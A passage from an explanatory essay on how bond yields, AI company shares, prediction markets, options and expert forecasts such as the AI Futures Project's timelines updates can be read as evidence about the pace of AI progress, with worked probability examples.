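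The gains that high-AI-beta shares made outside release weeks could be another sign of slow learning, unless they were a reward for risk. To test whether public excitement explained the gap in returns, Borri and colleagues controlled for Google searches about AI, and the gap stayed at about 0.69% a week. It was 0.52% when they measured AI use by closed models and 0.23% when they used open-weight ones, so if investors were slow to learn, it was mainly about companies tied to closed models.

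In other fields, investors have sometimes been very quick to pick up on information. Chow and colleagues cite the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, after which share prices seem to have pointed to the company responsible before officials published any finding. They also cite the economist Armen Alchian, who saw that lithium producers' shares rose 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests became public and guessed that the bombs used lithium.

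Those examples differ from AI because somebody already knew what fuel was in the bomb and trading could spread that knowledge, while nobody yet knows what AI will be able to do in 2035.

AI may also change how much people can learn from prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models a market in which many investors adopt a better forecasting algorithm. Their orders change prices, and everyone else learns from those prices. Prices become more useful to people who can't analyze public records well, but they can contain less information about newly discovered facts.

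### Why a wrong price can last

Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that if long-term real rates were three percentage points too low, at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. They thought it unlikely that professional investors would pass up so much money. But an investor who was sure the price was wrong might still do little about it, for several reasons.

The mispricing can grow before it is corrected. Suppose an investor with $100 borrows and sells $300 of 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielding 1.6%, betting that the yield will rise. If it falls to 0.6% instead, the bonds gain about 34%, and the investor loses $103 and has to close the position, so they would not profit even if yields later rose to 10%. A one-point fall is plausible, because the same yield had been below zero nine months earlier. A smaller bet would survive this loss, but it would also move the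 price less.

The reward may also come too slowly. If a share is worth twice its price and other investors take 20 years to recognize this, buying it earns only 3.5% a year more than an ordinary investment. A fund whose clients judge it every year will often prefer a different investment. One commenter on the AlphaGo essay similarly argued that people who invest other people's money have to rely on historical data and tend to forecast conservatively.

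Someone who bets on extinction can't collect afterwards, so the bet works only if other investors become frightened and sell before the catastrophe. Chow and colleagues reply that refusing the bet for this reason requires believing both that AI will take over almost overnight and that investors won't see it coming. That is fair for extinction, but abundance raises a milder version of the problem, because someone who expects AI to make everybody rich has little reason to take risks now for extra money later.

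A bet on AI can also make money for reasons unrelated to AI. An investor who bet against a 30-year inflation-linked bond at the end of 2022 would have made about 22% after inflation by March 2026, before costs, because the yield rose to 2.75%. But AI probably caused little of that rise, so the profit doesn't show that the investor was right about AI.

Many people did profit from AI early. Anyone who bought Nvidia at the start of 2023 had about 16 times their money by October 2026, and Anthropic's early backers did extremely well. These bets didn't face the same obstacles, since the buyers needed no borrowed money and the profits arrived within a few years. Their success is good evidence that investors correct prices when a technology starts to earn money. It is also evidence that the earlier prices were too low, since only luck could produce that return on a correctly priced share. It tells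 us less about bond yields, where a correction would have to come from beliefs about the 2040s.

### Other forecasters

People who don't trust prices can turn to forecasters who answer the question directly. Björkegren, and Andrews and Farboodi, use a Metaculus question that asks, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Volunteers each give a range of dates, and researchers take the median. The answer is much easier to interpret than a bond yield, but a volunteer who is wrong loses only points, and a system could meet the definition without changing economic growth. Chow and colleagues argue that the case for trusting markets doesn't extend to such sites, because nobody there can profit by correcting an error.

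A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if something happens within a stated period, such as a company releasing a model in a particular week, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. Prediction markets work less well for distant dates. If safe bonds yield 4%, a contract that pays $1 in ten years and earns no interest is worth only 68 cents even when the event is certain.

Unlike prices, expert forecasts can come with an explanation. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for a scenario called AI 2027, updates its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly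 earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The forecast jumped three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone.

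In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Earlier, the group had overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They deserve credit for publishing both misses, but they also campaign for a pause in AI development, so readers should consider possible bias in their forecasts.

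Expert forecasts depend on assumptions as heavily as valuations do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures model moves the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Peterson calculates that, to justify their private valuations in spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined yearly revenue of $2.79 trillion after ten years under one set of assumptions and $733 billion under another.

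| Source | What it forecasts | Who pays for an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year real yields | Growth and extinction risk over 30 years, mixed with other influences | Bondholders lose money |
| Shares in AI companies | Profits paid to those companies' owners | Shareholders lose money |
| Metaculus | The date of the first general AI system | Volunteers lose points |
| Prediction markets | Whether a stated event happens by a date | Traders lose their stakes |
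| AI Futures Project | When AI can replace the best AI researchers | Its authors lose reputation |

These forecasts answer different questions, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. AI could replace the best AI researchers in 2027 but take another 15 years to speed up the whole economy. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Halperin helped survey groups ranging from the public to AI researchers, and that most expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to economic growth.

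### How far should a price move change someone's mind?

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to fast AI progress over the next few years, and AI shares then rise after a model release. They think such a rise is 50% likely if fast progress is coming and 40% likely if it isn't.

Out of 100 cases like this one, fast progress is coming in 20, and shares rise in half of those, or 10. It isn't coming in the other 80, and shares rise in 40% of those, or 32. Shares therefore rise in 42 cases, and fast progress is coming in 10 of them, so the person should now give it a probability of 10/42, or 24%. This is close to the original 20% because shares rise almost as often when fast progress isn't coming.

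People sometimes disagree about whether a price move should raise or lower their forecast of AI progress. On the first trading day after Huang declared that OpenAI's Astra model had reached artificial general intelligence, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose 15%. Bond yields can be ambiguous too. Suppose that yields fall on release days with probability 30% under one theory and 60% under another if fast progress is coming, and 45% under both if it isn't. Someone who finds the theories equally plausible should expect a fall with probability 45% whether or not fast progress is coming, so seeing yields fall would leave the 20% belief in fast progress unchanged.

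The level of yields could be much stronger evidence than any single move, depending on how likely investors are to foresee fast growth. If yields would be very high when investors saw fast growth coming and low otherwise, and there is a 90% chance that investors would see it, low yields should cut a 20% belief in fast growth to about 2%. With only a 30% chance, the belief would fall to about 15%. People who disagree about what low yields mean therefore mostly disagree about how likely investors are to foresee fast growth, and the obstacles to correcting a price are a reason to put that chance below 90%.

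### Instruments that would be easier to read

A share price reflects all the outcomes investors consider possible, but the prices of some contracts depend on only some of those outcomes. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. An option to buy Nvidia at three times its current price has value only because investors see a chance of the price more than tripling, so its price is more informative about extreme outcomes than the share price is. Exchanges list such options for roughly three years ahead on single companies and about five on the S&P 500, which is long enough to test forecasts for 2027 or 2028 but not for the 2040s.

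Dividend futures pay according to the dividends that the companies in an index distribute in a given year. For the S&P 500, contracts cover about the next ten years. Subtracting the value of those years' dividends from the index leaves what investors will pay for everything later, which distant AI progress should affect most. In the earlier example of an $80 share, that remainder was about $50. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of growth on the remainder from the effect of the discount rate. Companies that return money mainly through buybacks, as Nvidia does, also contribute little to the index's dividends.

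The most relevant prices would be those of contracts tied to economic growth. Argentina in 2005 and Greece in 2012 attached growth-linked payments to some of their bonds when they restructured their debts, but the US government sells nothing similar. Chow and colleagues would like to see long-term GDP swaps, GDP-linked bonds and GDP prediction markets, among other instruments, traded enough to make their prices reliable.

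Even the price of a heavily traded growth contract would need adjusting before it could be read as a probability. Suppose the contract pays $1 if US growth averages 30% over the next five years, and investors give that a 20% chance. If it happened, people would be about 3.4 times as rich as they would be with 2% growth, and with γ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth only about 30% as much to them. The contract would therefore sell for about 7% of the price of a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date, and a reader who took that as the probability would think investors saw a 7% chance. If the buyers were instead people who expected to lose their wages to AI, they would need the dollar more in that future, and the price would overstate the chance.
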